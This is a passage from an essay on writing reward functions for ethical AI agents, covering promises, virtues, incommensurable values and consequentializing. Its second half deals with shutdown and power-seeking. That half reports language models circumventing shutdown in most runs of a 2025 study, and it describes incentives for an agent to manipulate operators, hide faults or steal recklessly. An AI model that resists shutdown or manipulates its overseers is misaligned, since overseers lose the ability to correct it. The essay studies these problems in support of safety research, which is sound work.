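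Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point out another drawback when they discuss a system that learns several ethical values in a fixed order of importance. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child. But a promise can sometimes matter more than a person's welfare. For example, a nurse who has promised to watch a patient shouldn't leave to bring a stranger an umbrella. A fixed order of the two values gets one of these cases wrong, while a weighted sum can get both right because it accounts for how much is at stake.

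For a risk of accidents, a finite penalty is often closer to what people want than either of the stricter forms. Someone who says that a delivery robot must never hurt anyone usually still wants it to leave the depot, which carries some risk. With a finite penalty, the designer has to decide openly how heavily to weigh accidents against deliveries. That may be uncomfortable, but she would otherwise make the decision without noticing.

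### Promises and the agent's own acts

A reward can depend on whether a promise was kept only if the trajectory includes both the promise and its outcome. If the courier tells a customer in the morning that a parcel will arrive by six, the trajectory must record the promise, the deadline, the arrival time and whether the customer released the courier from the promise. The reward can then subtract 5 for a broken promise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses promises as an example of what per-step rewards can't easily express unless someone carefully designs the state to include the relevant history. The episode must also last until the promise is due, because breaking a promise for next month can't affect the reward if the trajectory ends tonight.

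The reward can also distort which promises the courier makes. If the courier loses 5 points for breaking a promise and gains nothing for keeping one, it can avoid all risk by never promising anything. If it gains 1 point for each promise kept, it can collect points by promising customers things that would happen anyway. The designer might reward only promises that customers ask for, but each such correction requires her to write down more of what promises are for.

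Under a penalty, a broken promise is also just a loss of points that other gains can offset. If arriving late lets the courier make other deliveries worth 6 points, it gains 1 point overall by breaking its promise, even after the 5-point penalty. A person might make the same choice but would still owe the customer an apology. Knoks and Slavkovik say that saving the child is right but the dinner promise still counts for something, which explains why the rescuer feels she should apologise to her friend. A trajectory reward can take an apology into account, for example by giving back 2 of the 5 points if the courier makes one.

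Some duties concern only the agent's own acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Most people think he should keep his promise, although two broken promises are worse than one. Two different rewards give different answers:

| Abe's choice | Broken by Abe | Broken by others | Reward if all breaches count | Reward if only Abe's count |
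|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep his promise | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| break his promise | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Only the last column matches common opinion. It requires a trajectory that records who broke each promise, and a reward function for Bert that counts his own breaches instead of Abe's. This is easy in reinforcement learning, because each agent can have its own reward function.

Because this reward penalises an agent only for its own breaches, the agent can still avoid the penalty by getting another agent to break the rule. A courier could send a second robot through the garden, and the designer would have to decide whether that counts as the courier's own act. The reward also adds up breaches over time. Suppose the courier has a faulty wheel that will probably make it roll into two gardens tomorrow. It can avoid this by cutting through one garden today to reach the repair shop, and a penalty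 on every trespass favours doing so. Someone who thinks each deliberate trespass is wrong in itself would need a reward that distinguishes deliberate trespasses from accidental ones.

Ordinary morality also leaves people some freedom to favour themselves. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away would relieve twice as much pain, but you may keep them. A trajectory reward can express this permission by assigning both choices a reward of 1, but then it doesn't distinguish the generous choice. If generosity earns more, an agent that maximises reward will always give the tablets away, as if it were required to.

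To allow both choices, one theory in the encyclopedia uses two rankings. The first counts only other people's welfare. The second counts everyone's welfare but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Giving the tablets away ranks higher on the first, by 2 to 0, and keeping them ranks higher on the second, by 10 to 2, so both are permissible. The encyclopedia acknowledges that the factor of ten seems arbitrary.

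### Virtues and motives

Researchers have also written rewards for virtues. Tennant and colleagues collect several for games in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. The agent then learns from a moral reward calculated from these points or from the players' actions:

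| Moral reward for the agent | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: the sum of both players' points | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality: 1 minus the difference in points divided by their sum | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness: 1 for cooperating | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Another reward in the collection encodes a duty by penalizing the agent for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. The penalty depends on the past, but a per-step reward can express it because the state includes both players' last moves.

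The numbers make weaknesses easy to spot before training. Two players who both defect get the full equality reward, although both would be better off cooperating. The kindness reward is the same whether the partner returns the kindness or exploits it every time. A designer can correct these problems, for example by combining equality with kindness, one of the rewards that Tennant and colleagues list.

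They see this as a reason to write moral principles into rewards. Fixed rules don't cover every situation, and systems that learn morality only from human examples or feedback rarely come with guarantees. Their hybrid approach makes the principle explicit and lets the agent learn how to act on it. They cite a growing number of experiments in which agents trained with such rewards became more cooperative, though they acknowledge that the games used in these experiments greatly simplify real life.

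These rewards score behaviour, but a virtue also depends on why someone acts. Knoks and Slavkovik compare a person who donates to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying with one who donates to look good. Both donate the same amount, but only the first responds to the situation as she should. Similarly, a courier that asks out of respect for the owner can produce the same trajectory as one that asks only to earn the points.

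Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing for the difference by changing the circumstances. They treat a virtue as a stable disposition that lasts when incentives, partners or contexts change. They first measure how much of the virtue an agent shows on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, then change something and measure again:

retention = score after the change ÷ score before the change

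Suppose two couriers each ask at 90% of the gardens they cross. The designer then stops giving points for asking. The first courier still asks at 81%, a retention of 0.9, but the second asks at only 18%, a retention of 0.2. If they behaved the same way in the original environment, any trajectory reward there would have scored them the same. The designer could include the changed conditions in training and reward couriers that keep asking, but asking would then earn points there too, and she would no longer be testing what the couriers do without points.

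Ghasemi and Crowley also discuss a method that penalises an agent for departing from a "virtue prior", a template of how a virtuous agent would act. The penalty depends on the agent's action probabilities, so it is a function of the policy rather than an ordinary trajectory reward. In earlier experiments with an environment based on the game *Papers, Please*, a heavier penalty moved the agent's behaviour closer to the template. But the environment was very simple, and templates become harder to write as tasks become more complex.

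Their paper is a research agenda. They leave open whether methods like these can ultimately avoid reducing ethics to a single number, and they suggest that if the reduction is unavoidable, this may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning. For now, the retention test is more useful for evaluating a trained agent than for training one.

### Values without a common scale

A trajectory reward puts every trajectory on the same scale, so any two can be compared. Abel and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be "greater" than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better.

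This doesn't mean that she finds them equally good. If she did, an extra $100 a month in the secure country would make her prefer to move, but she may well remain undecided. A reward would have to give "stay" the same score as both "move" and "move with $100 more", since she doesn't prefer either one to staying. But it would also have to score "move with $100 more" higher than "move", because she would rather have the money. No three numbers satisfy all these conditions.

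The contradiction disappears if each option has two scores:

| Option | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| stay | 9 | 2 |
| move | 3 | 8 |
| move, with $100 more | 3 | 9 |

Moving with the extra money is better than moving without it, because it gives her more security and no less freedom. Staying is neither better nor worse than either kind of move.

But most training algorithms need a single number. If the designer adds the two scores, staying ties with moving at 11. If she measures security from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, moving wins by 83 to 29, although nothing about the countries has changed. Ghasemi and Crowley warn that when values have no common scale, a combined reward depends on how the designer scales its parts. If she keeps the scores separate, they don't determine which of the unbeaten policies to use.

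The designer can still make sensible behaviour optimal. An agent acting as an adviser, for example, could get a reward of 1 for explaining both options fairly and leaving the decision to the person, and 0 for pushing her towards either. This reward doesn't rank the two countries, so an agent trained on it has no reason to favour one. This approach works only if there is someone to ask and enough time for an answer.

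Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model human decisions with a similar division of work. In their model, people first judge the options by each value separately, then combine these judgements where they can, and finally decide, even if some options remain incomparable. On this view, people have to construct a complete ranking and don't always manage to, so a designer who asks them to score every trajectory may get numbers that don't match any settled preference.

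### What happens to moral theories in translation

Philosophers have a similar debate about translating moral theories. According to consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Critics object that this could justify convicting an innocent man to prevent a riot. Consequentialists can reply that the injustice is part of the outcome and makes it worse. Philosophers call this strategy *consequentializing* a theory.

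In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's recipe, which is to take the features of an action that are relevant under a theory and build them into the consequences. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that any plausible theory can be translated this way. The courier's designer did the same when she included the request for permission in the trajectory.

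The philosophers' claim is too weak to show that trajectory rewards can express every plausible morality. Brown assumes for simplicity that each act leads to one definite outcome, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions probabilities but sets them aside. The translation therefore ranks outcomes, not lotteries. Dreier's recipe for an absolute ban gives the forbidden act a "lexically prior negative weight", so avoiding that act takes strict priority. A trajectory reward can reproduce this priority for a finite list of definite outcomes, but not when risks vary continuously.

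Brown argues that some theories cannot be translated into consequentialist terms, even without probabilities. To make translation as easy as possible, he counts an entire possible world as an outcome and lets "the good" mean whatever we ought to maximise, even if nobody would ordinarily call it good. He then divides consequentialism into three conditions and describes theories that violate each of them.

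The first condition, which he calls *agent neutrality*, is that the ranking of outcomes must be the same for everyone. The usual translation of Abe's duty violates it, because Abe should prefer that Bert and Carl break their promises, while Bert should prefer that Abe and Carl break theirs. Some philosophers dispute that such duties conflict with neutrality. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) argues that some forms of deontology, the family of theories based on duties, are agent-neutral. In *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View*, Howard argues that agent-neutral value is compatible with restrictions on the agent's own acts. A designer who gives each agent its own reward function doesn't need to settle this dispute.

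*No moral dilemmas* requires that at least one available act is always right. Some theories reject this and hold that a person who has made two incompatible promises does wrong whichever one she keeps. A reward function can give both choices −5, but at least one will still be optimal. The trained agent takes the best option, and an optimal policy contains no indication that this option is wrong.

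The remaining condition, *dominance*, concerns whether verdicts on different choices fit a single ranking. For example, a polite guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of slices fits both choices. If the outcome also includes which slices were available, taking the medium slice when there is a large one differs from taking it when it is the largest, and a ranking is possible. Recording more in the outcome makes more theories translatable, just as recording actions allowed a reward to make any policy optimal.

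*Consequentializing and Its Consequences* asks whether we should translate theories in this way even if we can. One worry is that a translation may keep a theory's verdicts but lose its reasons. The encyclopedia uses the Ten Commandments as an example. On one religious view, lying is wrong because God wills us not to lie. The consequentialist translation also forbids lying, but because outcomes in which the agent lies rank below those in which it obeys the commandments. Brown avoids this worry by defining consequentialism as a claim only about which acts are right, not about why. He also considers the objection that building a consequentialist copy of a theory doesn't seem to make the original consequentialist, just as building a blue copy of a red house doesn't make the original house blue. His reply relies on defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximise. The original theory agrees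 with the copy about which acts are right, so it already implies that we ought to maximise what the copy counts as good. By that definition, the original is consequentialist too.

*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* makes a stronger objection to translating Aristotle's virtue ethics and Kant's ethics into consequentialism. Either the translation leaves out features that matter to these theories and gets some verdicts wrong, or it includes them and is no longer consequentialist in any substantive sense. A designer faces much the same choice with motives. If the trajectory doesn't record them, the reward can't distinguish the two donors. If the trajectory does record them and the reward gives a point for the right one, the reward contains a complete theory of right motives, and calling it a reward doesn't help her write that theory.

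Reasons matter in training because different reasons can support the same scores in familiar cases and different scores in new ones. The courier's designer might object to crossing without asking because owners have a right to decide who enters their gardens, or because an unexpected robot frightens them. Both reasons lead to the same table of four scores. But if an owner is away, crossing without asking still violates her rights, although it frightens nobody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that unless we understand why people prefer some options, we are unlikely to predict their preferences about new ones in a way they would endorse.

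Knoks and Slavkovik similarly object that reasons are more than numbers to add up. Going for a run is healthy but uncomfortable. A total of 2 for the run might be 5 for health minus 3 for discomfort, or 2 for some other benefit with nothing against it. They think using several reward functions would partly solve this problem. Separate functions at least preserve the respects in which an act is good or bad, even if a training algorithm later combines them.

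### Expressible but not natural

Even when a suitable trajectory reward exists, the designer may be unable to write it down. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 40 state–action pairs at each step, and so up to 40²⁰ trajectories, or about 1.1 × 10³². Scoring them all at a billion per second would take about 3.5 quadrillion years.

She therefore needs a rule much shorter than the list, but few rewards have one. If each trajectory either passes or fails, there are 2 to the power of 1.1 × 10³² possible rewards. A one-megabyte text file contains 8 million bits, so files up to that size can describe fewer than 2 to the power of 8,000,001 rewards. Almost every trajectory reward therefore needs a description too long for anyone to write in any language, so the claim that trajectory rewards can express any values is mostly about rewards that nobody could specify.

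The rewards people want are unusual because they have patterns. "Subtract 100 for every trespass" covers all 10³² trajectories in a few words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a list of people's comparisons between whole histories of the universe would be "extremely space-inefficient" and give little or no guidance in new situations. They think reward and utility functions are useful largely because engineers make them compact. But a short rule can still be hard to apply. Their example is a preference for road networks in which a round trip through every town costs less than some limit. Checking this for a large network can require an impractical amount of computation.

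We can call a value natural in a language if it can be described briefly in that language. The length of the description depends heavily on the language. The courier's rule takes one line of code if the program's inputs already include whether the robot asked and whether it crossed the garden. If the inputs are only camera images and sound, the designer also has to define a garden, an owner and a request, which could take thousands of lines. In English, she can write "Ask the owner before you cross a garden, and don't ask unless you mean to cross it," which is a complete instruction for a grader that understands English.

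The English version is short because the grader supplies the knowledge needed to interpret it. In the theory of computation, the shortest descriptions of the same thing in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A translator for English would have to understand English, and the best ones available are language models that take up many gigabytes. But the designer needs only one translator, and each new rule then adds just a sentence.

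Abel and Ho compare rewards to expressions in a language. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is a better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Goal languages likewise differ in which preferences they can express and in what they make easy to do. Per-step rewards allow efficient planning. Temporal logic can also express conditions on the order of events and makes it easy to combine simple statements. Programs that produce rewards can express both timing and combinations of goals, but some are easier to work with than others.

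Combining goals is one way to keep descriptions short. "Run the marathon" and "don't get injured" can form a single goal without anyone listing the training plans that satisfy both. But combining behaviours is different from combining goals. Abel and Ho describe a rat that learns one route past a small blue cheese to a big cheese, and another past a small pink cheese on the other side. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. The combined goal would lead it to plan a route that collects all three. They suggest that research on goals should pay more attention to description length, but they don't develop a theory of it.

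The length of a reward for a virtue depends heavily on the language it is written in. A program that detects considerate behaviour would be very long, and the game reward for kindness is short only because it reduces kindness to cooperating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call words such as "helpful" *thick* concepts, because they both describe and evaluate. To judge whether an act was helpful, we must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act helped them do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may approximate the meaning of many such concepts because they learn from human text. A designer may therefore be able to ask for considerate behaviour in one word, even if she can't define it.

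This weakens one objection to reward-based machine ethics, that nobody could write enough rules to capture a virtue. But it also makes the reward harder to inspect. Tennant and colleagues discuss Constitutional AI, a method in which language models judge another model's answers by plain English principles, such as preferring the answer that is "more ethical and moral". Anyone can read the principle, but the models learn how to apply it during training, in a form that people find very difficult to interpret. One grader might count a nod from the garden's owner as permission, while another might require a spoken yes. The courier's reward would then depend on which grader was used, even though the designer had written the same sentence for both.

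## Shutdown and power-seeking under different kinds of reward

Almost every designer wants an AI agent to let people switch it off. A reward function with no term for shutdown can still give the agent a reason to avoid it, because an agent that is off can't do much to get more reward. How often this happens depends on what the reward function takes as input.

### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

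Suppose an agent acts three times, choosing between two actions each time. Its first action either accepts shutdown or avoids it. If it accepts, its screen reads "off" for the rest of the episode, whatever commands it sends. If it avoids shutdown, it starts at position 0 and takes two steps, each to the left or right. We give each possible outcome an independent random utility and ask how likely the best outcome is to require avoiding shutdown.

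| Utility depends on | Outcomes after accepting | Outcomes after avoiding | Chance that avoiding is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| final state | 1 ("off") | 3 (positions −2, 0 and 2) | 3/4 |
| observation-only trajectory | 1 ("off" throughout) | 4 (one for each path) | 4/5 |
| trajectory that includes actions | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

Every outcome has the same chance of getting the highest utility, so we only need to count the outcomes. Going left then right ends in the same place as going right then left, so a final-state utility must give both paths the same value. An observation-only utility can give them different values because the screen shows a different position halfway. If the record also includes actions, each of the four pairs of commands the agent can send after shutdown makes a different trajectory, even though the commands have no effect.

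The gap grows with episode length. With ten steps of walking instead of two, there are 11 final positions and 1,024 paths. Avoiding shutdown is then best with probability 11/12 for final states and 1,024/1,025 for observation-only trajectories, but still 1/2 when the trajectory includes actions.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proved general results of this kind in 2021. In his main example, an agent sees a black-and-white image of 100 × 100 pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips a particular pixel first, it "dies", and its later actions change nothing. It then has only one possible observation history, compared with 10¹⁹⁶ if it survives.

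Turner takes any utility function over observation histories, which need not be random, and considers every way of shuffling its values among those histories. Under at least 10¹⁹⁶ out of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 shuffled versions, surviving is at least as good as dying. In the walking example, "off" gets the highest of the five utilities in one shuffle out of five. The theorem also covers smaller losses of control, such as an action that leaves the agent only two pixels to flip from then on. Most shuffled versions favour keeping more options open, and in that sense they favour power.

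The tendency to favour survival is weaker with per-step rewards. In Turner's example with a 2 × 2 image, survival leaves about 10²⁹ possible observation histories and death leaves one. Suppose the agent instead gets a reward for each image and maximises its long-run average reward, with the last image staying in place forever. Then only the last image matters, and there are 16 possibilities if the agent survives and one if it dies. The guaranteed share of shuffled rewards that favour survival falls to 16/17. Turner suggests that a random utility function over observation histories might therefore be far more dangerous than a random per-step reward.

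When histories include actions, the effect disappears. In a deterministic environment, the same number of histories follow each first action. We can turn any utility function that favours surviving into one that favours dying by swapping the values of the histories that follow each choice. The two kinds of function are therefore equally common, and an agent with a random utility function over these histories would look as aimless as the twitching robot from the coherence debate.

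Turner expects much the same in random environments, but his theorems apply to them only under certain symmetries. He agreed with a reader's counterexample, in which one action leads to one of two coloured lights and another leads to one of three, with equal probability for each light in a set. Shuffling utilities can't turn an even lottery over three outcomes into an even lottery over two, so the counting argument doesn't apply.

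### From random utilities to trained agents

These fractions depend on which differences between trajectories we count. If the screen showed the agent's last command after shutdown, the observation-only trajectories would also split four against four. The chance that a random reward favours avoiding shutdown would then drop from 4/5 to 1/2, although the agent would have no more control than before. If the designer didn't care which commands the machine receives after shutdown, all four shutdown trajectories would get the same utility, and the chance would return to 4/5. Including actions in the trajectory makes an agent safer only if the designer chooses a reward that uses them well, since half of the random rewards over full trajectories still favour avoiding shutdown.

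Designers also don't pick rewards at random. Turner later pointed out that Pac-Man earns points for eating dots and a football program for scoring touchdowns, and that most shuffled versions of such rewards are too irregular for anyone to write. Rohin Shah suggested that a similar result would hold if we gave simpler utility functions more weight. He withdrew the argument after a reader pointed out that describing a shuffled function can require describing the whole environment too. Since longer descriptions get less weight, the shuffled versions of a function could together have less weight than the original, even though they outnumber it.

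Some evidence suggests that the effect isn't confined to abstract counting. Beal and Smith gave a chess program random values for board positions and let versions that looked different numbers of moves ahead play each other. The versions that looked further ahead consistently won, although the values had nothing to do with chess. A move that leaves more options gives the program more chances of finding a high random number, so deeper search favoured mobility, which also helps win at chess. A program that looks only one move ahead has no such tendency.

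Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the reward functions compatible with what the agent learned in training. These can differ in the rewards they give to states the agent has never visited. Suppose one of them makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of any of n other unfamiliar states that the agent could keep returning to gives a different reward function, which is still compatible with training but makes avoiding shutdown best. At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions therefore make avoiding shutdown best. This is closer to the situation of a real agent, but it still counts every reward function equally, although training may produce some far more often than others. The argument also concerns rewards for states, so it doesn't carry over to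 rewards that depend on actions.

Turner wrote in 2023 that his results were correct in their narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies aren't optimal and a reward function isn't the trained agent's goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may predict little, since we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

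In experiments, whether language models resist shutdown depends heavily on the model and its instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three leading models of 2025 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team found that the three models it tested stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence about cases where the request is clear and a catastrophe is at stake. The results do show that current models can resist shutdown, but we couldn't have predicted which instructions would stop them by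 counting utility functions.

### Byrnes on corrigibility

A designer who has shutdown in mind doesn't have to accept the behaviour that most rewards favour. Steven Byrnes wants agents to be corrigible. By this he means that they should let people shut them down or change their goals. They shouldn't disable the off switch, press it themselves or persuade anyone else to press it, and they should repair it if it breaks.

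Part of the shutdown problem has the same form as the courier's rule. The agent should shut down if and only if someone presses the button. If the final state shows whether the agent is off but not whether anyone pressed the button, a final-state reward can't distinguish obeying a request from giving up on the job. A trajectory reward can give 1 for shutting down after a press or carrying on without one, and 0 otherwise.

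Byrnes argues that if people care about what happens on the way to an outcome, such as whether they can switch an AI off, it is a mistake to build AIs with preferences only about future states. He sketches an agent that gives each plan a single score based on how well it fits two learned concepts, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". The agent could still plan far ahead, invent things and debug its own code. But it would reject a plan to rewrite itself to stop respecting human control, because that plan would score badly on the second concept.

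Byrnes had described earlier research as a search for corrigible utility functions over future states. One of several objections from readers was that the best-known papers had defined utilities over histories, or rewards at every step. Researchers had already tried moving from final states to trajectories, so that couldn't be the missing solution. Byrnes accepted the correction.

Another reader noted that states contain records. If a logbook lists every event, a preference about its final contents can stand in for a preference about the whole history. Byrnes replied that an agent able to tamper with the logbook would do so. If the agent can't, the logbook is just a way of giving it preferences about histories.

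A third reader objected that preferences over trajectories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world. Citing Turner's results, the reader argued that they might even lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states. Byrnes had meant the term as broadly as possible, so that it includes even a rule against turning left now. Such a rule ranks every trajectory in which the agent turns left now below all others, and it gives the agent no reason to gather power. The two positions are compatible, because although a random utility over observation-only trajectories favours avoiding shutdown more often than a random utility over final states does, the designer can choose a trajectory reward that isn't random. Byrnes replaced "preferences over trajectories" in his essay with "any other kind of preference", meaning any that isn't only about future states.

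The same reader argued that "being able to turn off the AI" is about what would happen if someone tried. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its work when nobody presses the shutdown button, 5 for shutting down after a press and 0 for ignoring one. It shuts down if somebody presses the button, but before that it would give up almost 5 points to prevent the press, perhaps by hiding a fault or distracting the operator. If we swap the 10 and the 5, it tries to get someone to press the button. Only an exact tie removes both incentives. The reward makes shutdown coincide with a press, but the operator wants a button that would cause shutdown if she pressed it, even if she never does. A trajectory in which nobody presses the button doesn't show what the agent would have done if someone had, just as the courier's trips don't show how it would respond to a refusal.

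Byrnes answered that the score could cover the whole history, including any manipulation, which removes the incentive to manipulate if the agent's concept of manipulation is good enough. One reader expected a capable planner to look for plans that fool whatever recognises corrigibility. Byrnes compared the agent to Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Her concept of saving it guides her choices, so she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. But he acknowledged that a colleague with the same stated goal might disagree with her about unusual cases, and that an AI's concept of human control might likewise differ from ours. Adding the two scores also means that enough paperclips could outweigh human control, just as a large enough gain could outweigh the penalty for trespassing.

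### Would advanced AI care only about outcomes?

Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to have long-term goals. He thinks that inventing important new technologies requires planning towards a distant result, and that developers who avoid building systems that plan this way will eventually face others who build them. But he also thinks an agent can care about things besides distant results without losing much ability, since humans do and still invented rocket engines.

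In 2025, Byrnes and two readers discussed whether anyone expects advanced AI to care only about outcomes, a view Byrnes had attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky. One reader found the view unreasonably strong and doubted that Yudkowsky held it. In Yudkowsky's essay on coherence, the examples state or imply what each agent cares about, such as the number of lives a hospital saves. Yudkowsky also allows that someone might value the feeling of certainty while making a decision. He says this isn't a mathematical mistake, though it would be a strange priority when lives are at stake. Byrnes wasn't convinced, but he revised his text to ask why *someone* might expect AI to care purely about outcomes.

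The other reader expects smart AI systems to maximise a utility function over whole trajectories, and so agreed that they can care about more than the future, but objected that Byrnes hadn't written such a function down. Without a definite trade-off between paperclips and human control, we can imagine whichever trade-off suits the case at hand. Using different utility functions in different situations doesn't help either, because while the agent follows one of them, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it always will. Once written down, the function may also turn out to be so complex that an AI is unlikely to learn it.

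Byrnes replied that all of an agent's preferences can go into one utility function, but that this alone implies nothing about how the agent behaves. He accepted that he hadn't specified such a function and might get stuck if he tried. Byrnes thought he and the reader agreed about AI and differed only over what Yudkowsky believes. This surprised the reader, because Byrnes still hadn't said how his agent would make the trade-off. Both accept that advanced AI can care about how outcomes come about as well as the outcomes themselves. The harder question is whether anyone can specify a suitable mix and get an agent to adopt it.

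### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Elliott Thornley's approach is to stop the agent from comparing early shutdowns with late ones. In a 2024 paper he proved that, under certain conditions, an agent reliably prevents the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, and tries to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is. One condition, as Thorstad explains, is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. A trajectory reward that includes actions can break that condition by penalising tampering.

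Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, thinks such penalties are worth trying but may fail, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. An agent is resisting if it manipulates its user into keeping it running, but not if its user keeps it running because it does good work. As a backup, he proposes a simpler condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The length of a trajectory is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley counts an agent as preferring X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and as having no preference if it chooses between them at random.

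No trajectory reward can represent these preferences. Let ⟨1⟩ be a trajectory in which the agent makes one paperclip and then shuts down, and let ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨0, 3⟩ be trajectories in which it makes none at the first step and two or three at the second. An agent that wants paperclips prefers ⟨0, 3⟩ to ⟨0, 2⟩ but has no preference between either of them and ⟨1⟩. A reward would have to give ⟨1⟩ the same score as both ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨0, 3⟩, which need different scores. The woman choosing between two countries had the same pattern of preferences, but a large enough sum of money might make her prefer one country, whereas a POST agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths however many extra paperclips one of them contains. We can still write a separate reward for each length.

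A random choice between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use to the designer. But Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces a choice between definite lengths. Whatever it does, it gives every length some probability, because no later evidence could change its mind about a length that it had ruled out completely. Resisting therefore only changes the odds:

| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Average number of paperclips |
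|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. But for either trajectory length, allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip than resisting. A POST agent has no preference between the lengths, so it has no reason to give up a paperclip to change their odds.

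To prove that such an agent allows shutdown, Thornley first extends POST from trajectories to lotteries, using three conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy. He then assumes that the agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. For example, if you have no favourite among the flavours on an ice-cream shop's prize wheel, you won't bribe the seller to bias it. Together, these assumptions imply that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, which he calls *Neutrality*. If resisting always means giving something up compared with some way of allowing shutdown, and the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one, it never resists, even if it cares only about paperclips.

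Neutrality doesn't settle every choice, such as whether to give up a dollar now for three later. With further assumptions, Thornley proves that the agent picks the lottery X with the highest value of

u₁(X₁) + u₂(X₂) + …

where X₁ is what the lottery gives if shutdown comes after one step, X₂ what it gives if shutdown comes after two, and so on. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear. In the table, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down, although it may know perfectly well that it can. It can still make investments. Earning a dollar now and nothing later scores 1 + 1 = 2, while earning nothing now and three dollars later scores 0 + 3 = 3.

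This rule can compare all the lotteries that Thornley expects a deployed agent to face, so incompleteness no longer prevents a trajectory reward from expressing it, but the rule still violates independence. Suppose lottery X gives ⟨1⟩ with a probability of 80% and ⟨1, 5⟩ otherwise, and Y gives ⟨1⟩ with a probability of 20% and ⟨0, 5⟩ otherwise. The agent prefers X, which does equally well if shutdown comes after one step and better, by 6 to 5, if it comes after two. Now mix each lottery evenly with a guaranteed ⟨1, 0⟩. If shutdown comes after two steps, the X mixture averages 1.83 and the Y mixture 2.78, so the agent prefers the Y mixture. No trajectory reward can make mixing reverse a preference in this way. In the comparison by Subramani and colleagues, Thornley's rule belongs with the more expressive functions of the whole trajectory lottery.

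### Training POST agents, and objections

To train for POST, Thornley would give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length over a series of episodes, while preventing it from seeing or remembering its earlier choices. Suppose there are two lengths and two episodes. The agent gets 1 point in the first episode. In the second, it gets 1 point if it chooses the other length and ½ if it repeats itself. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability ½, like the memoryless agent that earned a reward for taking two different actions. Its first choice must be hidden because an agent that remembered it could simply switch. The designer can use an ordinary numerical reward over two episodes to train preferences that no reward over single trajectories can represent.

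Thornley and his coauthors tested the method on simple reinforcement learning agents, and he reports that it worked well. This supports the claim that agents can learn to choose randomly between trajectory lengths, but it doesn't show whether capable agents would extend this habit to the uncertain choices in his proofs.

He also discusses several ways a neutral agent could behave badly, including recklessness. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it stays on afterwards. Stealing makes immediate shutdown 99% likely, while working makes it only 1% likely. Working earns the user $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more for any given trajectory length. Thornley replies that because the agent allows shutdown, people can switch it off and retrain it to care about not stealing. But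 retraining can't undo serious harm the agent did before anyone stopped it.

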